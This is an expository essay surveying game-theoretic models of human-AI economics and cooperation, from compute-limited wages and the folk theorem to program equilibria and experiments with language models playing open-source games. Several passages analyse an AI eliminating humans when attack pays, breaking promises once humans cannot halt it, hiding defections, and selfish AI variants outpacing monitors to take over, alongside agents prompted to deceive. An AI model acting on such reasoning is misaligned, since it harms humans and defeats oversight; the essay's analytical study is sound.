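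*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work but that computing power is limited. A person who does a task frees the computing power an AI would have needed for it, and the value of that computing power limits what the person can earn. If an AI would need $5 of computing power to replace an hour of someone's work, that person can earn up to $5 an hour. Wages stay positive, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero as computing power grows.

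Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because some of them could always form a "no-AGI zone" and produce as they did before. The equilibrium in the theorem amounts to such a zone, since humans deal only with each other. In Restrepo's model, workers as a group therefore do at least as well by trading with the AI economy as they would in the isolation that the theorem predicts. The argument fails if the zone needs scarce land or energy and the AI economy could outbid workers for it.

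People may also be useful to an AI that outperforms them at every task. In the model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), humans can earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every domain if they are sufficiently better at coordinating teams. In one example, highly productive workers lose their jobs as AI improves, while less productive workers who coordinate well move into AI teams. The wages of both groups fall.

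However, flexible prices do not guarantee that AI will remain useful to people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarises a market model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or more machines. Some machines are prone to copy themselves too much, and buyers cannot reliably tell them apart from the rest. In every stable equilibrium of the model, machines make only more machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

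Lifting the ban on borrowing would help only if the AI wants something humans make. Otherwise, the AI would never buy from humans, and they could not repay what they borrowed to buy from it. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers a superintelligence that wants zinc and is strong enough to take whatever humans have. Humans can respond by producing only enough for themselves. The superintelligence then does best to pay for zinc in advance, provided that it is patient enough and values the zinc more than what it could get by ignoring humans. Thompson suggests that even a superintelligence better than humans at producing zinc might buy it from them, because its computing power would be more valuable for other work.

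The lack of growth, by contrast, is essential. With a fixed stock of money, rising output would normally lower prices. Suppose AI products became 10% cheaper every year and a human spent 1% of their remaining savings on them annually. The savings would shrink by 1% a year, but the amount the human bought would rise by about 10% a year. The human would eventually have almost none of the world's money but would still gain more from AI each year.

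Redistribution could have a similar effect. Suppose a human gets 100 per dollar from an AI and 1 from itself, and a government transfers 2% of the AI's money to the human in each period. For the human, this is equivalent to the AI spending 2% of its money on human products. The human does better buying from the AI when that share is above 1/99, or about 1%, so it would spend everything on the AI, for a payoff of 1.96, compared with 1 from spending only on itself.

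Fixed spending shares make it harder for agents to start trading when both would benefit. An agent that could change its shares might spend 1% of its money on the other agent once, then stop if the other bought nothing in return. It would lose at most 1% of its money, whereas with fixed shares it would eventually lose everything. But letting agents change their shares would not change the theorem about humans and AIs, because the AIs in that theorem never have a reason to buy from humans.

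### A follow-up with impatient agents

The March paper treats agents as infinitely patient, so the benefit a human gets from buying once adds nothing to the long-run average. With a discount factor of γ, a human who keeps spending a dollar on itself gets 1 in each period, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). If spending the dollar once on an AI gives 100, the human should buy from the AI when γ is below 0.99; if it gives a million, the threshold rises to 0.999999. Better AIs therefore require more patient humans for the theorem to hold, which makes the theorem's conclusion least plausible for the superintelligent agents in the paper's title.

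Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, a follow-up from November, introduce discounting and let agents' choices depend on who has the money. In their trading example, two humans, H1 and H2, and an AI pass around a single unit of money. Whoever has it must spend it, and gets the following utility:

| Buyer | From H1 | From H2 | From the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
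| **H1** | not possible | 5 | 100 |
| **H2** | 100 | not possible | 80 |
| **AI** | 30 | 30 | 1000 |

In the equilibrium that Yang and colleagues describe, the humans buy from each other and the AI would buy only from itself. If H1 bought from the AI, it would get 100, but the money would never come back to it. By buying from H2, H1 gets 5 every second period, which is worth 5/(1 − γ²). This is at least 100 if γ is about 0.975 or higher. A less patient H1 would buy from the AI, so the AI would be useful to it.

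The follow-up presents its approach as multi-agent reinforcement learning, but Yang and colleagues check this equilibrium by hand and train no agents on the trading game. Their numerical results come from problems in which a single worker or firm makes all the decisions. The example therefore provides no evidence about which equilibrium the agents would reach by learning.

It would also be a poor test of that question, because it has only one equilibrium if each agent must choose optimally whenever it has the money. The AI always does best by buying from itself, so H2 does best by buying from H1. H1's choice then depends only on its patience, except at the exact threshold where it is indifferent.

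The two-agent game from March would be a better test. Suppose each agent learns by gradually shifting its spending share in whichever direction raises its own long-run payoff. In the example with three equilibria, agents that start by spending 60% of their money on each other move to full trade, and agents that start at 20% stop trading.

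## The claim that intelligent agents will adopt the Golden Rule

François Chaubard's essay *Perhaps the Golden Rule is a Nash Equilibrium assuming Sufficient Intelligence* is far more hopeful than the models of conflict above. It responds to a talk by Carlsmith on the dangers of advanced AI. Chaubard argues that cooperation and mutual respect benefit everyone when agents interact over time, so treating others as one would like to be treated is a Nash equilibrium for sufficiently intelligent agents. On this view, humans have discovered this policy, capable AI systems will discover and adopt it too, and the greater danger is an AI that is not intelligent enough. Chaubard suggests we might "just make them smarter", and later adds that they must also be self-aware.

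This argument has three steps: the Golden Rule is an equilibrium (existence), intelligent agents will find it (discovery), and they will then follow it rather than any other equilibrium (adoption). Chaubard supports these steps mainly with observations about people and animals. Intelligent species such as dolphins and elephants show signs of empathy, and people who master one field often broaden their interests, as Bill Gates did when he turned to philanthropy. But humans, dolphins and elephants are all social animals whose ancestors depended on one another, which is not true of AI systems. Gates also had many human goals from the start, so his example is weak evidence that an AI with one goal would acquire others.

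### Supplying the missing game

Chaubard's phrase "interacting over time" suggests a repeated game, in which the same players play the same stage game many times and can react to past moves. Suppose the stage game is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and there is no fixed last round.

A player who follows the Golden Rule literally cooperates whatever the other does. Two such players are not in equilibrium, because either could defect in every round and get 5 each time instead of 3. An equilibrium with cooperation needs a penalty for defecting. Suppose both players cooperate until one of them defects, after which both defect forever.

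Let γ be the discount factor. A player who keeps cooperating gets

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of

5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/2. Conditional cooperation is a Nash equilibrium when the agents are at least this patient.

The discount factor γ can also include the chance that the players meet again. If there is a 10% chance after each round that the relationship ends, γ is 0.9 times what it would otherwise be. An AI agent that deals mostly with strangers it will never meet again has almost nothing to lose by defecting, however intelligent it is.

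Defecting forever is a harsh response from anyone who wants their own mistakes forgiven. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is closer to the Golden Rule. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. This is unprofitable only if 3 + 3γ ≥ 5, so an equilibrium with this more forgiving strategy is possible but requires a discount factor of at least 2/3, which is higher than permanent defection requires.

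Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor. Against a player who always defects, cooperating reduces the current payoff from 1 to 0 and does not change that player's later moves. Showing that cooperation is an equilibrium therefore does not show that intelligent agents will cooperate.

### The folk theorem

Repeated games usually have many more equilibria than these. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a version for players who discount the future. A combination of average payoffs per round is feasible if the players could produce it by some mixture of outcomes of the stage game. If a feasible combination gives each player more than their minmax payoff, it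 is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided that players are patient enough and can observe one another's moves.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player whose opponent is certain to defect can still get 1 by defecting. No equilibrium can give a player less than this on average, since the player could do better by responding as well as possible in every round.

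The proof generalises the calculation above. The players follow a plan that gives a certain player v per round. If that player deviates, the others hold the player to the minmax payoff, m, forever. Let M be the most the player could get in a single round. Deviating is then worth at most M once and m in each later round, so it is unprofitable if

v ≥ (1 − γ)M + γm, or γ ≥ (M − v)/(M − m).

Since v is greater than m, the fraction on the right is below 1, so some discount factor is high enough. For mutual cooperation, the fraction is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2, as before. Fudenberg and Maskin let players coordinate on a public random signal, such as a coin toss, so that a plan can have the same expected payoff in every round. Without a signal, players can approximate the same averages by taking turns.

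The theorem covers some very unequal arrangements. Suppose A and B both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds A defects and B cooperates, and any departure from this pattern leads both to defect forever. A averages 4 per round and B 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.85 or higher, neither gains by departing from the pattern. B accepts the exploitation because 1.5 is still better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. If A is an AI and B is a human, this pattern is an equilibrium for the same reason mutual cooperation is.

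Cooperation is also harder to sustain if players can hide what they do. Suppose the other player notices a defection with probability d, and a defection that goes unnoticed has no consequences. Conditional cooperation then requires γ ≥ 1/(1 + d). The threshold is 1/2 if the other player notices every defection, but about 0.91 if it notices only one in ten. A more capable AI might be better at hiding its defections, which would make cooperation harder to sustain.

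Cooperation is even harder to sustain when the players know which round is the last. In the prisoner's dilemma, they will defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first, which leaves permanent defection as the only equilibrium outcome. Peace between humans and AGIs broke down in the same way when attackers kept their earnings from trade. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this can change if each of two players has a tiny probability of being irrational, in the sense of following some fixed plan regardless of its own interests. A long but finite game can then have equilibria with payoffs close to any above the minmax. The payoffs depend on the kind of irrationality the modeller assumes. Doubt about how an AI will behave can therefore make either cooperation or exploitation possible.

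### Threats that keep everyone miserable

Jessica Taylor's *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (2023), a blog post written as a dialogue, describes an equilibrium that every player hates. One hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the settings, and each prisoner's payoff in a round is the negative of the temperature. In a single round, 30 is the dominant strategy, because turning one dial down by a degree cools the prison by 0.01 degrees whatever the other prisoners do.

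In the repeated game, everyone nevertheless sets their dial to 99. If anyone goes below the required setting, the required setting for the next round is 100. Otherwise it is 99. A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 cools the prison by 0.69 degrees now but makes the next round one degree hotter. This isn't worth doing if γ is at least 0.69. The folk theorem permits the outcome because 99 degrees is slightly better than the minmax of 99.3 degrees, which is the temperature when one prisoner chooses 30 and all the others choose 100.

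It may seem absurd that prisoners would punish someone for making them more comfortable. Nash equilibrium allows such threats because nobody has to carry them out as long as everyone obeys. A stricter concept, subgame perfection, rules out empty threats by requiring the players' strategies to form an equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points reached only if someone deviates.

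Taylor's example passes this test if the prisoners are patient enough. Suppose someone has just deviated and the required setting is now 100. A prisoner who refuses to punish and chooses 30 cools the prison by 0.70 degrees in that round, but keeps the next round at 100 degrees instead of 99. Refusing is unprofitable if γ is at least 0.70. The prisoners punish because it is the quickest way to get back to 99.

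A follow-up post, *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, uses a simpler threat, in which everyone chooses 100 forever after any deviation. These strategies also form a Nash equilibrium if the prisoners are patient, but they fail the test. Once the punishment has begun, nothing a prisoner does can make it worse, so each would do better to choose 30.

Fudenberg and Maskin prove that, with two players, the folk theorem still holds when equilibria must be subgame perfect. With three or more, their proof requires that the players' payoffs can vary independently, so that the group can reward each punisher without also rewarding the player punished. The theorem can fail without this condition, and Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player game with identical payoffs in which the minmax is 0 but no subgame-perfect equilibrium has an average payoff below 1/4. Taylor's prisoners also have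 identical payoffs, so the theorem does not cover them and their equilibrium has to be checked directly, as above.

Conditional cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is also subgame perfect, because the punishment, permanent defection, is itself an equilibrium that neither player would gain by abandoning alone. Subgame perfection therefore does not single out the Golden Rule, since mutual cooperation, permanent defection and a prison kept at 99 degrees all satisfy it.

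Taylor's equilibrium would be fragile in practice. Two prisoners who turned their dials down together would cool the prison by 1.38 degrees, which is more than they would lose in the next round. A reader of the follow-up post simulated agents that switched between four strategies, favoring those that had earned more. In all ten runs, every agent ended up choosing 30. But the agents started with random strategies, so the simulation suggests that such an equilibrium is unlikely to arise, not that agents already in it would escape.

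Greater intelligence would not help a prisoner who had to act alone, since each prisoner is already playing a best response. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, make a similar objection to the hope that greater capability will bring cooperation. They argue that the danger is settling in a bad equilibrium, not failing to find one. Their examples include pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, a form of cooperation among sellers that comes at their customers' expense.

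One of Taylor's characters concludes that punishment is useless, because it makes worse equilibria possible without adding better ones. This is true if players are infinitely patient, as the dialogue assumes at that point. For less patient players, severe punishment can make cooperation possible. If players in the prisoner's dilemma could hold each other to a payoff of −3 instead of 1, the threshold for mutual cooperation would fall from 1/2 to 1/4, at least for Nash equilibrium. The same threat would also sustain outcomes worse than permanent defection.

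### An attack that ends the game

The folk theorem assumes that a player who deviates will play against the others again. An attack that permanently removes the other player, as in the conflict between humans and AGI discussed earlier, violates this assumption.

Suppose two players each get 3 per round from cooperating. Either can instead spend a round attacking, which yields nothing in that round but eliminates the other. The survivor then controls all the resources and gets 4 in every later round. With discount factor γ, attacking is worth 4γ/(1 − γ) and continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), so attacking is better when γ is above 3/4. Patience now favors attack rather than cooperation, because a more patient agent gives more weight to the gains in later rounds.

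Sufficiently patient players have no reason to attack if the survivor would get less than 3 per round, perhaps because the other player's work is worth more than the resources it uses. Third parties could also punish an attacker, if the attacker could not remove them too. Chaubard's claim therefore needs a premise about how much agents are worth to one another alive, and that premise can be false even if the agents are intelligent.

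### A partner that is growing stronger

The theorem also assumes that the stage game is the same in every round. If an AI will stop needing humans on a known date, that date can act like a last round, and cooperation can break down in every earlier round because the players expect defection in the next one.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models this change as a series of bargains in which humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans get enough to maintain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise it produces a fraction θ of its full output, so θ measures its independence. The AI may also care about human welfare, to a degree that Mohseni calls its alignment.

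An AI that does not care about humans, and that humans cannot harm, will give up resources only in return for what humans add to its output. If it produces its maximum output with humans and gives them a share x, it keeps 1 − x of that maximum. Without humans, it would produce a fraction θ of the maximum. It therefore gains from a deal only if x is less than 1 − θ, and no such deal exists when θ reaches 1. The AI's capability multiplies both sides of this comparison, so it does not affect the result.

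In one of Mohseni's examples, AI has made resources three times as productive in human hands, and humans need a third of all resources to be as well off as before AI. Exchange can provide this only while θ is below 2/3, and even then an AI with strong bargaining power may give humans less. Humans could still get more if they could impose large enough losses on the AI. If the AI needs nothing from them, those losses would have to exceed a third of its maximum output.

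The AI could promise to keep sharing after it became independent, but humans might not believe it. Mohseni analyses this problem with a two-period model. After the first period, humans can halt the AI's development and keep the current agreement, or let development continue and bargain again once the AI is stronger. They halt if they expect the new agreement to be worse for them, even when continuing could make both sides better off.

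The parameters of Mohseni's numerical example show how much such a halt can waste. In the first period, an AI that does not care about humans depends heavily on them and has little bargaining power. Humans get about 62% of the resources, for a payoff of 0.84, and the AI's payoff is 0.76. Suppose the AI would be fully independent in the second period. It would then willingly give humans nothing, leaving them the 0.13 they get when bargaining fails, so they halt. Yet the more advanced AI would make resources so productive that 19% of them would also give humans 0.84, and the AI would get a payoff of about 81. Both sides could therefore gain from a binding promise of slightly more than 19%. Without a binding promise, the AI would do better to break its word as soon as humans could no longer halt it.

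Mohseni tried many values for the AI's later independence and bargaining power. With no alignment, humans halted wastefully in 65% of cases. At an alignment of 0.8 out of 1, the figure rose to 86%, because a fairly caring AI gave humans so much in the first period that they had more to lose. At 0.998, the figure fell to zero. These percentages depend on the values tried and are not estimates of what will happen.

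The agreements in this model come from the Nash bargaining solution, a rule for dividing gains that is distinct from Nash equilibrium. The limit on exchange does not depend on that rule, but the figures for halting do. Mohseni also assumes without proof that AI systems become more independent as they become more capable. If they do, greater capability weakens the reason Chaubard gives for cooperating, and humans have to rely on the AI's goals or on their own ability to impose losses on it.

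### What could select the Golden Rule

Binmore (2001), in *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, offers a better way to defend a claim like Chaubard's. Binmore points out that repeated games have many cooperative equilibria, so the difficulty is to explain which one people will play. He proposes that fairness principles like "do as you would be done by" survived because they helped people agree on an equilibrium without a fight. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, describes fairness norms as a device for selecting one of infinitely many efficient equilibria. On this account, the Golden Rule is a way of choosing an equilibrium, while the threat of losing future cooperation keeps players in it.

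The simplest reason to expect agents to select one equilibrium over another is efficiency. Agents that can communicate have a reason to leave any equilibrium that is worse for all of them, such as permanent defection or the prison at 99 degrees. To rely on this argument, Chaubard would have to prove that the agents can trust one another enough to change strategies together, which may be easier if they can read each other's code. Even then, an efficient equilibrium need not treat agents equally. The arrangement that gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5 is efficient, because no feasible outcome gives B more without giving A less.

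An evolutionary argument would start from a population in which more successful strategies spread. Suppose agents meet in pairs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each agent either cooperates conditionally or always defects. With a discount factor of 0.9, two conditional cooperators get 30 each and two defectors get 10 each. When a conditional cooperator meets a defector, it gets 9 and the defector gets 14. Conditional cooperators therefore do better on average once they make up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. With a discount factor of 0.6, they need to make up more than half. Long relationships thus make it much easier for cooperation to spread, although a lone cooperator among defectors still does worse than they do.

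This result compares only two strategies. To prove that intelligent agents will adopt the Golden Rule, one would also have to show that cooperation resists other strategies and that developers copy and modify AI systems in a way that resembles the process in the model. Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, objects to Binmore's use of the folk theorem, arguing that its equilibria lack dynamic stability in games with several players. An argument based on pairs of agents may therefore not extend to a large population of AI agents.

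In Mohseni's model, selection can favour selfish AI variants over aligned ones that share resources with humans. Variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so selfish variants grow faster unless they are penalised. If aligned variants give humans 20% of their resources and a selfish variant loses half of its own when caught, monitors must catch it more than 40% of the time to keep it from spreading. If the monitors are drawn from the AI population, and catch selfish variants 80% of the time when every monitor is aligned, selfish variants take over once they exceed half of the population.

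Players may also settle on an outcome because it stands out. Game theorists call such an outcome a focal point. Binmore notes that the symmetry of the prisoner's dilemma makes equal cooperation a focal point, but that real games are seldom symmetrical. Humans and AI systems may differ in power, needs and lifespan, and the Golden Rule gives poor guidance to agents with different tastes. An AI that did not mind being shut down might see nothing wrong with doing the equivalent to a person. Anyone arguing from focal points would have to show that both sides regard the same outcome as the obvious one, and expect each other to do so.

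Binmore's own principle allows for different tastes because the fair agreement is the one people would accept if they did not know which role they would have. But the result also depends on how much weight society gives to each person's gains. Binmore expects social evolution to adjust these weights until the fair division matches the Nash bargaining solution. If that is right, an AI could inherit a human sense of fairness and still come to regard a small share for humans as fair once humans had little to bargain with.

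## The claim that agents who can read each other's code will cooperate

Cooperation in a repeated game depends on the threat of losing cooperation later. AI agents might be able to cooperate even if they meet only once, because each could read the other's program before acting. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may condition their play on each other's source code, which would allow kinds of commitment that people cannot make. Unlike the Golden Rule claim, this one comes with an exactly specified game and proofs. The proofs show that cooperation can be an equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but not that it is the only one.

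### Programs as strategies

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the players get the original game's payoffs for those actions. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player could get a higher expected payoff by submitting a different program.

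For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), two players who submit it get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and so gets at most 1. Submitting the identical program is therefore a best response, and the pair is an equilibrium. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the same idea to work by Howard and McAfee in the 1980s.

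Defecting still gives a higher payoff than cooperating against any fixed action. But a player who changes programs can now change the other player's action too, which makes cooperation possible without a second round.

Tennenholtz extends the construction to all finite games. If every player submits the same program, each program plays its part in an agreed plan. If one player's program differs, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff. A program equilibrium can therefore produce any combination of payoffs that independent mixed strategies can produce and that gives each player at least the minmax. As with the folk theorem for repeated games, these payoffs can be unequal. Suppose A's program cooperates 60% of the time and B's always cooperates. A expects 3.8 and B expects 1.8, but B would get at most 1 by submitting any other program.

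The construction is fragile because it compares the programs' text rather than their behaviour. Caspar Oesterheld, who has designed several alternatives, says that an extra space would break it (*Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan 2026). So would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", even though it means the same thing. Two players who both want to cooperate would then defect against each other and get 1 each. To avoid this, they have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which is hard if they write their programs at different times or for more complicated games.

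### Programs that search for proofs

Barasz and colleagues describe a program, FairBot, that searches for a proof instead of comparing text. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also be used to reason about programs.

When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. The outcome follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself. A system can therefore prove that its own proofs of P are reliable only if it can prove P anyway. This is surprising because one might expect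 it to be able to prove this reliability for any P, including false ones.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If there is a proof of A, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if there is a proof of B, then A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B.
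3. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove step 3, because it follows from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player who switches from FairBot to a defecting program therefore gets 1 instead of 3, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. Differences in spacing, wording or programming language do not matter, provided the proofs still work.

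A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues note that a version checking every proof up to some length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops the version of Löb's theorem that such programs need. Oesterheld says the two programs' limits need not be the same.

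Löb's theorem leads these programs to whichever action they try to prove, even if the other action is better for the players. Consider a program that defects if it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. The argument above applies with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, so two such programs defect against each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove what happens when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. Exchanging the two actions turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 5, and the other program, which cooperates, gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked this proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

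FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. Peano arithmetic alone cannot prove that such a search will fail, so PrudentBot looks for the second proof in a stronger system, which adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

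### Programs that simulate each other

A program could instead run the other program and respond to its action. But if both players submit a program that runs the other and copies its action, each simulation starts another and neither program ever outputs an action. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the resulting action.

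When two of these programs meet, they start a chain of simulations in which each program has probability ε of being the last. The chain continues beyond n programs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so it ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.2, the average chain has five programs, and only about 1% of chains have more than 20. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that, and so on back to the first. Both players therefore always cooperate, and each gets 3.

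Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.2 and defects with probability 0.8. The defector expects

0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8,

which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. A player might also try defecting only some of the time. If the player's program cooperates with probability p, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.2 + 0.8p. Since the simulated choice and the real one are separate random draws, the player expects

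1.8 + 2p − 0.8p².

This increases throughout, from 1.8 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1, so full cooperation is the best response and two of Oesterheld's programs form an equilibrium.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, and the two have the same threshold. Occasional defection is unprofitable only if ε is at most 1/3, so the chance of another simulation must be at least 2/3. With the same payoffs, tit-for-tat needs a discount factor of at least 2/3. A smaller ε lowers a defector's expected payoff but requires more computing. When ε is 0.01, that payoff is only 1.04, but the average chain has 100 programs.

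Programs of different kinds can also cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that Oesterheld's program and FairBot form a cooperative equilibrium. If there is a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates, and so does Oesterheld's program, whether or not it runs a simulation. A proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates would therefore make it cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The players do not have to agree in advance on a method or on the text of their programs.

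With three players, simulation becomes much harder. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.8, each simulation starts 1.6 more on average, and the process may never end. A program could simulate just one of the others at random, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which this does not support cooperation. In the example, everyone gets 6 if all three cooperate. Player 2 or player 3 can gain by defecting, and player 1 can fine one of them. If player 2 defects and player 1 fines it, player 2 still gets 8. Its payoff falls to 5 only if player 3 defects as well. So when player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 is cheating or punishing player 3, and does not know whom to fine.

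Cooper and colleagues solve this with a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. The position of the first number below ε determines how many earlier rounds a program simulates. The program runs every program, including itself, on shortened copies of the list, so each simulated program has fewer rounds to simulate and the process must end. The result is like the history of a repeated game, which shows who defected first. With such a list, simulation-based programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff.

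Without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. Cooper and colleagues prove that a similar method still works if each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action, as in the three-player example. No one has yet determined exactly which outcomes simulation can support in other games.

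### Why mutual defection is still an equilibrium

None of these results removes the original equilibrium. If one player submits a program that always defects, nothing in the other program can change its action, so the other player's highest possible payoff is 1, which it gets by always defecting too. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs, however much the programs can observe about one another.

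The argument for selecting cooperation is stronger here than in the repeated game. In the earlier population of conditional cooperators and defectors, a lone cooperator did worse than the defectors around it because it lost the first round. FairBot has no such loss, since it gets 1 against a defector, as another defector would, and 3 against another FairBot. In a population of only these two programs, FairBot does better than defectors if it has any chance of meeting another FairBot. Oesterheld's program loses a little against defectors by cooperating outright. With ε at 0.2, it gets only 0.8 against a defector and must make up more than 1/7 of the population to do better than defectors. With ε at 0.01, about 0.5% is enough.

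Duclaux and colleagues tested selection with a library of eight programs, including FairBot with a limit on proof length, and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They found three groups of equilibria: one in which players always cooperate, one in which they always defect, and a single symmetric equilibrium in which both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use FairBot at least 1/9 of the time. In simulations where programs with higher payoffs became more common, every population ended in full cooperation. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did.

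These results depend on which programs are available. Someone could write a program that cooperates only with programs that always defect, and in a population with enough of these, defectors would do best. Even without such programs, FairBot does not fully protect cooperation. Unconditional cooperators do as well as FairBots when everyone cooperates, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. PrudentBot prevents this by defecting against unconditional cooperators, which keeps them from becoming common.

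### Experiments with language models

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) could cite only one published work on machine learning in program games, a 2020 paper by Adrian Hutter. Language models make new experiments possible because they can read and write programs.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) begins by testing whether models can predict a strategy's behavior from its code. The researchers gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right 88% of the time with comments removed and the strategies' names disguised, and 84% of the time with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string.

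That accuracy would be enough for cooperation if the mistakes were random. If each player's program classifies the other correctly 84% of the time, and cooperates when it classifies the other as a conditional cooperator, the expected payoff is about 2.81 each. A program that always defects has an expected payoff of 1.64 against one of them. Conditional cooperation does better than constant defection when accuracy is above about 63%. But a player who wants to exploit a program that reads code will look for code that the program misclassifies, so average accuracy on code that wasn't written to deceive it overstates its accuracy against such a player.

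Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each of ten stages, two agents each wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds against each other. Before writing its next program, each agent saw the other's previous one and the results. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

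The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not do much better than those opponents. The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less after that. Over time, the agents moved to simpler programs resembling tit-for-tat, which respond to past moves. Their cooperation seems to have depended more on the repeated rounds than on reading code, so it is weak evidence for program equilibrium.

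Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population of the three types. A population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of only deceptive agents. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the plain payoff-maximisers took over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the results approximate program equilibria, but they compare only three types of agent. To establish an equilibrium, they would have to show that no other program does better. In a game with ten rounds, for example, a program that copied tit-for-tat until the last round and then defected would do better against tit-for-tat.

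*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with strategies written in ordinary language. One player has 60 units and either shares them equally with the other or takes them all. A language model reads both players' strategies and determines whether the first player's strategy implies sharing or taking. Each player plays once in each role, and each additional unit adds less benefit than the one before. If one player takes and the other shares, the taker gets 7.55 in total and the sharer gets 3.43. Mutual sharing gives each player 6.87, and mutual taking gives each 4.11. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

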